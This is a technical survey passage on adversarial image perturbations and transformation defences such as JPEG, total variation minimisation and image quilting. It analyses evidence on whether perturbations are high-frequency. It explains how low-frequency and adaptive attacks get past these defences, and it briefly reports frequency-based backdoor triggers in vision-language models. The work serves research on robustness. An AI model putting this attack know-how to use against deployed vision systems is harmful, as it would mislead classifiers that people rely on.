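The method limits the damage but does not undo it, and no other method can do fundamentally better. Candes and colleagues considered an oracle that reveals exactly which values of the signal are non-zero. Even with that information, the reconstruction error can be about as large as ε, because part of the contamination is indistinguishable from a change in those values.

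In their tests on a photograph of boats, the error in the rebuilt image was slightly larger than the error in the measurements. They scaled the 65,536-pixel image to length 1, took 25,000 measurements and added noise of length 0.0789. Total variation minimisation returned an image at a distance of 0.0837 from the original. When they instead rounded the measurements to one digit, the rounding error had length 0.0824 and the rebuilt image was at a distance of 0.0843 from the original.

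### The method of Guo and colleagues

Guo and colleagues first discard part of the image at random. For every colour value at every pixel they draw a number X that is 0 or 1, with a probability of 0.5 for dropping the value. They then look for an image z that agrees with the given image x on the remaining values and has low total variation. Their objective is to minimise

‖(1 − X) ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z),

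where ⊙ multiplies two images entry by entry and λ is 0.03. This value is not comparable with λ = 1 in the example above, because their pixel values run from 0 to 1 and their error term is the plain Euclidean length, not half its square.

According to the text, the method keeps a pixel when X = 1, but the weight 1 − X in the printed formula ignores those pixels and uses the others. At a probability of 0.5, this makes no statistical difference because the kept and dropped sets follow the same distribution.

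The definition of total variation is also odd. Guo and colleagues write it as a sum of the Euclidean lengths of the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns, treating each row or column as a whole. Suppose two neighbouring rows differ by 100 at one pixel because of an edge. An extra difference of 1 elsewhere in the row raises that length from 100 to only 100.005, whereas it would raise a pixel-by-pixel sum by 1. Taken literally, the formula would barely penalise small oscillations in any row that contains a strong edge. This may just be loose notation, since the solver they used is normally described as working pixel by pixel.

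That solver is based on the split Bregman method, from Goldstein and Osher, in *The Split Bregman Method for L1 Regularized Problems*. Total variation is awkward to minimise because an absolute value has no slope at zero, which is exactly where the flat parts of the solution lie. The method gets round this by treating the differences between neighbours as separate unknowns d, which must eventually agree with the image u. It then repeats three steps:

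1. With d fixed, update u. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its observed value and its neighbours, adjusted for the differences in d.
2. With u fixed, move every difference towards zero by a set amount, and set it to exactly zero if it is smaller than that amount.
3. Add the remaining mismatch between d and the true differences of u to a running correction, which enters the next round.

The steps repeat until the image hardly changes. Goldstein and Osher found that the first step needs only a rough solution, since later rounds correct it. A dropped pixel's observed value gets a weight of zero, so its new value comes entirely from its surroundings. Getreuer describes this as a special case of denoising called inpainting, which people also use to fill in missing parts of pictures.

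Suppose we keep only the first, third, sixth and eighth pixels of the eight-pixel example and use the same squared error with λ = 1. The clean row leaves 0, 0, 10, 10, from which the method returns plateaus of 0.5 and 9.5. The row 1, −1, 1, −1, 11, 9, 11, 9 leaves 1, 1, 9, 9, from which it returns 1.5 and 8.5. The oscillation vanished when all eight pixels were present, but now it shifts each plateau by a whole level because the values that would have cancelled it are gone.

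The average shift left by randomly dropping pixels shrinks as flat regions grow. For an oscillation of one level, the shift is typically about 1/√m levels in a flat region of m pixels, or 0.1 levels for 100 pixels. Its direction is also random, so the attacker can't control it.

The reconstruction can also misplace the edge, because the fourth and fifth pixels, on either side of the jump, are both missing. Any values between the two plateaus that don't fall from the fourth pixel to the fifth give the same total variation, so minimising it doesn't determine where the edge belongs. In an image, the rows above and below help to place the edge, but thin lines and small details may have too few surviving pixels for this to work.

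Guo and colleagues borrow the procedure of compressed sensing, but its theorem on exact recovery does not carry over, because it concerns a different kind of measurement. Every Fourier coefficient depends on every pixel, so a few hundred coefficients jointly hold information about a detail anywhere in the image, while a kept pixel holds information only about itself. If a feature is one pixel in size and that pixel is dropped, no reconstruction method can recover it.

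### Perturbations on the remaining pixels

Guo and colleagues expect perturbations to be small and localised. Their method drops pixels, which can remove a localised change, and minimises total variation, which can flatten a small one.

Dropping values at random is unreliable on its own, even when the perturbation is localised. If an attacker changes ten values, the chance of discarding all ten is 1 in 1,024. An attacker who changes few pixels may also change them by a large amount, and if a pixel differs from its neighbours by 100 levels, most of that difference remains after moderate smoothing.

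Most attacks in this literature spread their changes across the whole image. Suppose that an attack moves each of the 150,528 values in a colour image by 8 grey levels. After the method drops about half of them, roughly 75,000 values remain, and each is still wrong by 8. The Euclidean length of the error falls by a factor of √2, but only because there are fewer values, so the perturbation is as strong as before relative to the remaining data.

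The defence therefore depends on the smoothing. As the eight-pixel example shows, smoothing removes weak changes that alternate quickly on a flat background. It leaves shifts of whole regions, and may leave changes that run along existing edges. Guo and colleagues show one photograph in which the perturbation has almost disappeared from the background, which fits this account. They acknowledge that the method also alters more detailed areas of the image, but expect little harm because nobody designed those alterations to mislead the network. That is reasonable if the attacker is unaware of the defence, but an adaptive attacker could design the perturbation with those alterations in mind.

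The theory of noisy measurements offers only a weak guarantee here. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, consider an image that consists of k frequency patterns, plus a perturbation of Euclidean length at most η. They prove that a standard recovery method, basis pursuit, returns an image within 6η of the original. But the attacked image is already within η of the original, which is a bound six times tighter. The recovered image may well be closer than the attacked one in practice, but the theorem does not establish that.

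### Guarantees for a few corrupted pixels

Much stronger results are possible when the attacker may change only a few pixels, by any amount. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018) designed a defence for this case in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*. They assume that k DCT coefficients describe the image almost completely, and that the attacker has changed at most t pixels. The defender knows t, but not which pixels changed or by how much.

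Keeping the k largest coefficients of the attacked image would not be enough. One extremely bright pixel contributes to every coefficient and would distort the result. Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the image and the corruption in alternation, with an algorithm called iterative hard thresholding:

1. Subtract the current estimate of the corruption from the attacked image, and keep the k largest DCT coefficients of what is left.
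2. Subtract the previous estimate of the image from the attacked image, and treat the t pixels with the largest differences as the new estimate of the corruption.

The procedure works because of an uncertainty principle: a picture made of few wave patterns must spread over many pixels, so it cannot resemble a few isolated dots. When the product of k and t is small enough compared with the number of pixels n, only one combination of image and corruption fits the data well. The remaining error then depends on how much of the original lay outside its k largest coefficients, not on how much the attacker changed the t pixels. The guarantee covers every perturbation of this kind, including one by an adaptive attacker.

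Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out that the printed theorem omits the condition on k and t, although the proof uses it. They also work out explicit constants, and their version of the guarantee requires 27kt to be smaller than n, even for the most favourable transform. Bafna and colleagues tested their method with up to 55 changed pixels on handwritten digits, where n is 784 and k is 40. With those values t must be below 0.73, so the proven guarantee does not cover even one changed pixel.

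Such constants are often far too cautious, as in the original work on compressed sensing, and the method helped in the tests. On small pictures of clothing, an attack on 30 pixels cut accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction raised it to 83.1%. However, the attacks did not take the defence into account. Bafna and colleagues also note that a corrected image close to the original may still get the wrong label, since another adversarial image may lie within the remaining error.

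Larger photographs are harder to rebuild because they need more coefficients. An adversarial patch, a printed disc about 80 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 pixel image, caused more corruption than the algorithm could tolerate. The researchers instead searched for the block whose removal left the simplest image. Later, *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) proposed a defence that switches between recovery algorithms according to the error it observes. "Adaptive" in the title refers to the defence, not the attacker.

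None of this extends to attacks that change every pixel slightly. Bafna and colleagues state that no algorithm can solve their recovery problem when the only limit is on the largest change to any pixel. Such a perturbation can itself be a simple wave pattern. Adding it to an image made of k patterns gives another image made of about k patterns, so an algorithm cannot tell from the data which part the attacker added.

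Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove a bound for this case, but it depends on the largest frequency coefficient of the perturbation. In a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing each pixel by one grey level can change a single coefficient by as much as 224. The bound is useful only if the perturbation is spread thinly over many frequencies, and an attacker can choose one that isn't.

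## Whether adversarial perturbations are high-frequency

People who call adversarial perturbations "high-frequency noise" may mean that most of the perturbation's energy is in fine detail, that this detail changes the classifier's answer, or that the classifier is more sensitive to fine detail than to smooth changes. JPEG compression and total variation minimisation depend mainly on the second claim, because discarding detail helps only if that detail caused the error. The third claim matters for what an attacker could do instead of relying on fine detail.

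### Energy, effect and sensitivity

A perturbation can have most of its energy at high frequencies and still fool a classifier after a filter removes them. Suppose the correct label in a toy classifier leads by 3.5 points. Each unit of a smooth pattern lowers the lead by 4 points, and each unit of a fine pattern with the same energy lowers it by 1. An attacker adds one unit of the smooth pattern and three of the fine one, so the lead falls by 7 points and the label changes. Energy is the square of the amplitude, so the fine pattern holds nine tenths of it. A filter that removes the fine pattern completely still leaves a fall of 4 points, so the label stays wrong.

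Researchers measure a perturbation's energy at each frequency by subtracting the original image from the attacked one and computing the DCT or Fourier transform of the difference, usually averaging the results over many images. Part of the high-frequency energy they find arises because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, which turns smooth waves into square ones. If the gradient across eight pixels is a half-cosine, its sign is four pixels of +1 and four of −1. About 18% of that step's energy is at higher frequencies than the half-cosine, and this part has no effect on a linear classifier with this gradient.

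Some studies measure the effect of different frequencies by filtering the perturbation, adding what remains to the clean image and checking the classifier's label. Others filter the whole attacked image. This is closer to what a defence does, but it also removes image content, so an error may come from losing either that content or part of the perturbation.

A network's sensitivity to different frequencies can be measured without an attack. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, add a single wave of fixed Euclidean length to each image and record the error rate for every frequency, which gives a "Fourier heat map". On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, their waves had a length of 4. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels has a maximum length of 1.74 on these images, so the map shows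 the response to fairly strong, unoptimised noise. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, instead use the Fourier transform of the network's gradient, which gives the slope of the output along each wave. They found that the sensitive frequencies vary with the dataset, training method and architecture.

"High" is also a relative term, and Yin and colleagues use it in comparison with photographs, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. By that standard, even white noise, which has equal energy at every frequency, is high-frequency. In an 8×8 block, 16 of the 64 DCT patterns have fewer than four half-waves in each direction, so three quarters of white noise's energy is in the other 48.

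### The case for fine detail

Das and colleagues reasoned that JPEG would discard adversarial noise because the noise is invisible. Researchers who designed attacks held a similar view. *Guessing Smart* (2018) says that most attack methods produce high-frequency perturbations, as is apparent from typical examples, and describes the leading defences as filters that remove such noise.

A better argument is that networks can rely on fine detail that people cannot see, which an attacker can then change without anyone noticing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. They show eight images for which a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, labelled the barely visible high-frequency part correctly and the low-frequency part wrongly, although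 the low-frequency part looked almost like the original. Deleting the fine detail from such an image is an adversarial perturbation if the perturbation budget allows a change that large.

Yin and colleagues found that high-frequency detail carries a lot of information. They trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs after removing all but the high frequencies. The networks reached 50% accuracy on images that looked nearly blank until rescaled for display.

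The same paper also measured perturbations directly. PGD perturbations against an ordinarily trained network had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies than natural images do, but that energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies, as in white noise. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network had a spectrum much like that of natural images.

The heat maps were less favourable to the defences, showing that ordinarily trained networks made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker could easily find errors by searching among low frequencies, and that nobody should expect JPEG to withstand worst-case perturbations.

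Wang and colleagues tried to make a network less responsive to fine detail by mixing each weight in its first-layer filters with the neighbouring weights. At the strongest smoothing setting, accuracy under PGD with a budget of about 8 grey levels rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack, with a clean accuracy of 70.7%. Smoothing the filters should have helped far more if fine detail were the main source of the network's vulnerability.

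### Differences between datasets

The high-frequency account works best on CIFAR-10, and much of its early support came from that dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They attacked ordinarily trained networks with PGD and took the DCT of the output's gradient with respect to the perturbation. The gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and at low to middle frequencies on the other two datasets. The pattern was similar for a different architecture, for resized images and for attacks with a Euclidean budget.

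These are measurements of sensitivity. Maiya and colleagues argue that the gradient is proportional to the perturbation, but that can hold at best for a Euclidean step, since the sign function changes the spectrum. Their second, more direct experiment restricted PGD to one of the 64 DCT frequencies at a time and measured the network's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful against ordinary networks, while low-frequency attacks were more successful against adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, adversarial training improved accuracy across the spectrum but did not reverse the trend.

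They also trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, which lowered accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks for small pictures evidently depend less on low frequencies than networks for large photographs do.

Image size alone does not explain the difference. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, filtered PGD perturbations and added what remained to clean images. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage than a low-frequency part of the same bandwidth. The low-frequency part did more damage on CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size but fall into 100 classes instead of 10, and on Tiny ImageNet. Both parts were harmful on all three datasets, so removing either one would often leave a working perturbation.

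### Differences between networks

Huang and colleagues also varied the network while keeping the images and the attack the same. They trained one ResNet-18 normally, one on images without high frequencies, and one adversarially. The CIFAR-10 results below use a low-pass filter that keeps the central 16×16 of the 32×32 frequencies, and a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 grey levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after low-pass filter | Accuracy under PGD |
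|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
| On low-pass images | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.05% |
| Adversarial | 82.0% | 78.6% | 51.7% |

Filtering out high frequencies lowers the accuracy of the network in the second row by only half a percentage point, so the network hardly uses them. PGD still defeats it almost every time, because PGD follows the gradient, which points towards the frequencies the network has learned to use. The energy of the perturbations had moved into the low frequencies, and the outline of the 16×16 square is clearly visible in their spectrum.

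This is a problem for defences that retrain the classifier on transformed images. Retraining makes the network better at using the image components that JPEG or total variation minimisation keeps. An attacker who computes perturbations on the retrained network may get perturbations made of exactly those components, even without knowing that the images are transformed. Huang and colleagues used a plain low-pass filter, so their result makes this likely for JPEG but does not measure it.

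Adversarial training has a similar effect on larger images. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) compares the DCT energy of perturbations computed on two ImageNet networks. The perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network had more low-frequency energy.

### Between high and low

Dividing the frequencies into just low and high may be too coarse. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used wavelet packets, which split an image into a low and a high band and then split each band again. Three rounds of splitting gave them eight bands. They computed the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked images in each band. This similarity is 1 if the two differ only in strength, and it falls as the perturbation alters the pattern.

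Averaged over three datasets, four networks and two attacks, similarity after the first split was 0.783 in the high band and 0.999 in the low band, which fits the usual view that perturbations are high-frequency. After the third split, however, the most altered band was the upper part of the lowest band from the second split, with a similarity of 0.647, compared with 0.770 for the highest band. Zhang and colleagues conclude that significant perturbations are in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands.

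Cosine similarity does not measure the perturbation's energy, though. The same perturbation lowers it more in a band where the image has little content. If the perturbation is at right angles to the image's content in each band, a similarity of 0.647 means that the perturbation is about 1.2 times as long as that content, and 0.9996, the figure for the lowest of the eight bands, means that it is about 0.03 times as long. The lowest band then holds the larger perturbation if the image's content is more than about 42 times as long there as in the most altered band. The study therefore shows where attacks change an image most relative to its original content, which is not necessarily where most of the perturbation lies.

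Zhang and colleagues' own attack experiments also indicate that an attacker can succeed without changing fine detail, even on CIFAR-10. The attacks changed images in selected frequency bands, using only the network's output scores. Changing only the lowest-frequency band fooled a ResNet-50 in 95.5% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the band with the lowest similarity.

### Attacks confined to low frequencies

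*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) gives the clearest test of whether adversarial perturbations need fine detail, because it allowed the Carlini–Wagner attack to change only the lowest frequencies. These frequencies came from the DCT of the whole image, not of 8×8 blocks. The attack targeted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. A year earlier, Guo had led the paper that proposed total variation minimisation as a defence. The last column converts the reported mean squared errors into grey levels.

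| Share of frequencies in each direction | Values the attack can change | Success rate | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2 |

The attack still succeeded on every image when it used one sixty-fourth of the values, and the perturbation was only about 1.6 times as long. High frequencies allow a smaller perturbation, but they are not necessary for an adversarial image. The successful attacks are enough to show this, whatever the average spectrum of ordinary perturbations.

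The 1/8 row is a particular problem for JPEG. Perturbations in this row have at most 27 half-waves across 224 pixels, so each half-wave is at least 8 pixels wide, the width of a JPEG block. Inside a block, such a pattern looks like a uniform shift or a gentle slope, which JPEG preserves best. Total variation minimisation also leaves such broad changes largely intact.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also tested JPEG with an attack that uses only the final label. The boundary attack starts from an image that the system already mislabels. It adds random noise, moves towards the original photograph, and keeps each step only if the label is still wrong. Against JPEG at quality 75, the ordinary version made no progress in 30,000 queries, while a version with low-frequency noise reduced the average error to about 8 grey levels per value. The same happened when the defence reduced the image to eight grey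 levels. The attacker did not need to know which transformation was in use, but could observe the defended system's labels, and is therefore stronger than one who has only the network's weights.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with equally many frequencies in each set. The attacks used iterative FGSM with momentum, and the targets included the four best defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet images. Low frequencies always worked best, so restricting an attack to them does not help simply because it leaves fewer directions to search.

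Each of the four defences put a processing step in front of an adversarially trained network: a learned denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric distortions, or median smoothing. Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on the network alone, as an attacker unaware of the defences would. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded much more often than unrestricted ones against these defences. They succeeded as often against the winning entry, the denoiser, as against the network without it. The defences had been protecting against the high-frequency perturbations that the usual attacks tend to produce.

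Restricting the frequencies made attacks weaker against undefended networks and on CIFAR-10. People could also see the low-frequency perturbations at the competition's budget of 16 grey levels. Maiya and colleagues found such perturbations imperceptible on larger images, where they mostly used a budget of 4. Forcing the attacker towards low frequencies therefore helps a defender who cares only about invisible changes, but how much depends on the budget.

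### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these results concern convolutional networks, but many systems now use vision transformers instead, which cut an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They passed attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing bandwidth and recorded accuracy at each setting.

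As the filter let through more detail, the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For three transformers, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that the harmful part of a perturbation is in the middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks and in the low and middle frequencies for transformers. If so, a defence that discards fine detail works less well for transformers.

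Their finding for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found the low-frequency part more harmful there. A difference in method could explain this. An ordinary network does badly on any heavily filtered image, and the one that Huang and colleagues trained classified only 18.4% of clean Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly at half bandwidth. An attack cannot lower accuracy by more than that, so filtering the whole image makes low frequencies look harmless. The peak of 40% is still roughly the most that a low-pass filter of this kind could recover for those networks without retraining, even if the attacker knew nothing about the filter.

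Results from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, seem to support the older view that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered 1,000 ImageNet images and compared CLIP's internal representations before and after. The representations of clean images and of images with random noise changed little. Those of attacked images changed abruptly once the filter removed middle and high frequencies, even when the attack could change each pixel by at most one grey level. An attack confined to low frequencies needed a limit of 16 grey levels to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack did with 2, and it left visible waves.

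Attacks can succeed using only low frequencies, but they need larger perturbations. Nie and colleagues show this with their own low-frequency attack, although they write that attacks "inevitably" exploit the middle and high frequencies. The restriction increased the largest pixel change by a factor of 8 for CLIP and the Euclidean length by a factor of 1.6 for the ResNet-50. These figures are not directly comparable because both the measures and the frequency bands differed.

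The choice of attack affects the spectrum of the perturbation even without an explicit frequency limit. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) computes perturbations in the compressed representation of an image generator, whose decoder tends to produce smooth structures. The energy of these perturbations was concentrated near zero frequency, while attacks that changed pixels directly spread theirs into higher frequencies. In *TESSER* (2025), which computes perturbations on vision transformers, a smoothing term lowered the high-frequency share from 53–56% for an earlier attack to 45–47%. These shares were calculated from the logarithm of the spectrum, which shrinks large differences, so they understate how uneven the energy is.

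*FreqDoor* (2026) reports that low frequencies also work best for backdoors in vision-language models, where an attacker alters the model to respond to a hidden trigger. On one model, low-frequency triggers succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for middle-frequency and 3.2% for high-frequency triggers. But the image-quality figures imply that the low-frequency triggers changed the images about eight times as much as the high-frequency ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of frequency itself. A planted trigger also differs from a weakness that the model acquired by itself.

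### How far the first premise holds

The evidence that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency is strongest for standard gradient attacks, such as PGD, on ordinarily trained convolutional networks and CIFAR-10 images. In that setting, the high-frequency part of the perturbation does the most damage, though the low-frequency part is harmful too. Results with CLIP give some support for larger photographs, as long as the attacker uses standard methods and a small perturbation budget.

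The idea that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency is doubtful for convolutional networks on ImageNet, because these networks are most sensitive to low and middle frequencies. It is even more doubtful for adversarially trained networks, networks trained on smoothed images and, judging by evidence from small images, vision transformers. It is false for attacks designed to use low frequencies.

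On many networks, an attacker gets the largest effect for the smallest change by altering fine detail, so a defence that removes fine detail can force the attacker to make larger and sometimes visible changes. Early tests of JPEG and total variation minimisation used attacks with no limit on frequency, so their results do not cover attackers who accept larger changes to avoid relying on fine detail.

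## What the early experiments measured

The studies from 2016 to 2018 tested image cleaning against attacks that did not account for it. Their results are relevant to the middle two premises: that a classifier can still recognise an image after the transformation, and that it gives the right label again once the transformation has weakened the perturbation.

### JPEG at one quality setting

In August 2016, Dziugaite and colleagues used FGSM to attack OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and then compressed the attacked images at quality 75. The attacker knew the network's weights but not that the images would be compressed. Without an attack, OverFeat classified 58% of the validation images correctly.

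| ε, in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

In one example, the network classified a photograph as an agama, a kind of lizard, with 99% confidence. After a change of one grey level per pixel, it classified the image as a rock crab with 93% confidence. JPEG compression restored the agama label with 96% confidence. When the change was ten grey levels, compression seldom helped. The researchers called JPEG "far from a solution" because even these larger perturbations are barely visible to an untrained eye.

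They also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well as JPEG at ε = 1. For each attacked image, they computed the change that JPEG made, shuffled its values at random and added the shuffled change to the attacked image. Shuffling keeps the size of the change and its mix of large and small values, but destroys its arrangement. Accuracy fell to 7%, well below the 23% on untreated attacked images. JPEG's success at ε = 1 therefore depends on how its changes are arranged.

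The control does not show which feature of the arrangement matters. JPEG changes an image most where it already varies, near edges and in texture, while shuffling spreads the same changes over smooth areas and across the colour channels. Dziugaite and colleagues gave no figure for clean images with the same noise, so part of the drop to 7% may come from the noise damaging the picture. They wrote that they did not yet understand why compression reverses small perturbations.

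A month earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had varied the JPEG quality while keeping the budget at 16 grey levels. Their attacker also knew the weights and ignored the transformation. They took the images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and measured the share that the transformation returned to the correct label, which they called the "destruction rate". With iterative attacks, the rate reached 80 to 90% for blur, noise and JPEG, but none undid every attack. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with FGSM or its basic iterative version.

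One-step FGSM perturbations survived these transformations best, although iterative attacks are stronger against an undefended network. The same was true when Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images and photographed the prints. With perturbations limited to 16 grey levels, printing and photographing undid 12.5% of FGSM attacks, 40.4% of iterative FGSM attacks and 72.2% of attacks that iterate towards the label the network considers least likely. The researchers suggest that iterative attacks exploit subtler patterns, which break more easily because they depend on many pixel values fitting together.

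Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, found that adversarial images of handwritten digits were similarly fragile. They used FGSM images in which the attacker raised ε only until the label changed, so each image lay just past the decision boundary. The attacker knew the weights and expected no transformation. Shifting the digits sideways by one pixel restored the correct label in 65.29% of cases, a slight blur in 58.60%, and trimming the image by one pixel in each direction and enlarging it again in 78.28%. Weak random noise restored it in only 28.41%.

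Shifting an image by one pixel leaves the strength of each frequency practically unchanged, so the shift cannot have worked by removing fine detail. The blur may also have worked partly because the adversarial perturbation is fragile. Turning every pixel black or white worked best, restoring 99.24% of the digits. The clean digits were almost purely black and white, so this rounding returned the altered digits nearly to their original state, much as JPEG does with a photograph whose original values lie on JPEG's quantisation grid.

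### Varying the quality and retraining the network

In May 2017, Das and colleagues compressed attacked images at nine JPEG quality settings, from 100 down to 20. The images came from CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, with one small convolutional network for each. The attacks were FGSM and DeepFool, and the attacker knew the network's weights but not the defence.

DeepFool's success fell most steeply on CIFAR-10 at quality 100. Coarser compression generally reduced the errors on that dataset further, up to a point, and then they rose again. The researchers attribute this rise to the distortions that JPEG itself introduces at low quality. CIFAR-10 images are especially affected because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Each contains just 16 JPEG blocks, so coarse rounding in one block can spoil a large part of the object.

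Das and colleagues then retrained the networks on compressed images. They started from the original weights at quality 100, retrained the resulting network at quality 90, and continued in steps of 10 down to 20. Networks retrained at low quality did best on low-quality images and worst on high-quality ones. To avoid relying on a single setting, the researchers combined the predictions of all nine networks on the image at all nine qualities, counting each of the 81 predictions as a vote.

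| Images | Original network, no compression | 81 votes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 82.88% | 83.19% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 28.97% | 79.57% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.44% | 82.71% |
| Traffic signs, no attack | 97.83% | 98.59% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM, ε = 0.08 | 41.00% | 73.37% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.19% | 91.70% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the two FGSM budgets are about 5 and 20 grey levels. The DeepFool figures for the undefended networks are surprisingly high, given that DeepFool is meant to continue until the label changes. The search may have stopped early, or the perturbations may have been too small to survive rounding to whole grey levels when the images were saved.

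The attacker in this table computed the perturbations on the original network, while the defender used retrained ones. This is a transfer attack, so the change of network may account for part of the recovery. Graese and colleagues measured this effect when they retrained their network on transformed digits. Even with no transformation at test time, the retrained network correctly classified 56.93% of the attacked digits, while the original network classified none correctly. The 81 votes combine this effect with those of compression and averaging over many predictions, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

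Das and colleagues also attacked the retrained networks one at a time and found that each attack had little effect on most of the others. They suggested that if an attacker learned of the ensemble, the defender could switch to a different set of JPEG quality levels. This would protect the system only until the attacker learned of the new set.

### Image quilting and total variation minimisation

In November 2017, Guo and colleagues compared five transformations on ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of about 76%. They compressed images with JPEG at quality 75, reduced each colour channel to eight levels, and applied total variation minimisation after randomly dropping half of the pixel values. For cropping, they cut 30 random 90-by-90-pixel squares from each 224-by-224 image, enlarged each square to full size and averaged the network's predictions.

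The fifth transformation, image quilting, is a computer graphics method that Efros and Freeman introduced in 2001 to synthesise textures. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training photographs. To clean an image, the method replaces the pixels at each position on a grid with the stored patch whose values are closest. In some experiments, it instead picks one of the ten closest patches at random. Neighbouring patches overlap, and the method joins them along a cut chosen to hide the seam.

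The quilted image contains no pixels that the attacker has altered, but the attacked image still determines which patches the method chooses. The attacker therefore keeps some influence over the result.

Guo and colleagues first gave the attacker the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 but no knowledge of the transformation used as a defence. They tested four attacks, FGSM, iterative FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, at several strengths. Without a defence, FGSM succeeded on 80–90% of images and the other three on nearly all. Total variation minimisation and quilting restored accuracy to 30–40%, and cropping to 40–60%.

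Cropping worked best, although it does not smooth away fine detail. Enlarging a crop about two and a half times also stretches the perturbation, which shifts it to lower frequencies. The researchers concluded that adversarial images are sensitive to the position and scale of the perturbation. They also noted that the network had trained on randomly cropped images but not on images altered by the other transformations.

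By contrast, quilting's accuracy hardly fell as the attacks grew stronger. A small change to an image patch often doesn't change which stored patch matches it most closely, so the output stays the same. But quilting severely reduced accuracy on clean images, which suggests that its own distortions caused many of the errors.

The researchers next trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same attacked images. This was again a transfer attack, since the perturbations came from the ordinary ResNet-50. All the transformations now worked much better, and quilting withstood 80 to 90% of the attacks even at the greatest strengths. The best combination used cropping, total variation minimisation and quilting with a different architecture, Inception-v4. Its accuracy was about 71% under each of the four attacks, compared with 75.10% on clean images.

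Finally, the attacker had the retrained networks but did not know the transformation. The average length of the perturbation was set to 6% of the image's length.

| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
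| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The last row shows ensemble adversarial training, a rival method that trains a network on FGSM images computed against several networks. It resisted FGSM well and the other attacks badly. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the transformations, because the attacker did not know part of the defence, but also favours adversarial training, because the network was trained on one of the attacks.

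The quilting results show how much the transfer setting had overstated the defence's robustness. With a retrained ResNet-50 and perturbations of the same relative length, quilting gave between 64.11% and 65.59% accuracy when the perturbations came from the ordinary network, but between 30.51% and 39.55% when they came from the retrained one. Clean accuracy was about 70% in both experiments. Access to the retrained network's weights therefore let the attacker lower accuracy by a further 26 to 34 percentage points, even without knowing anything about quilting.

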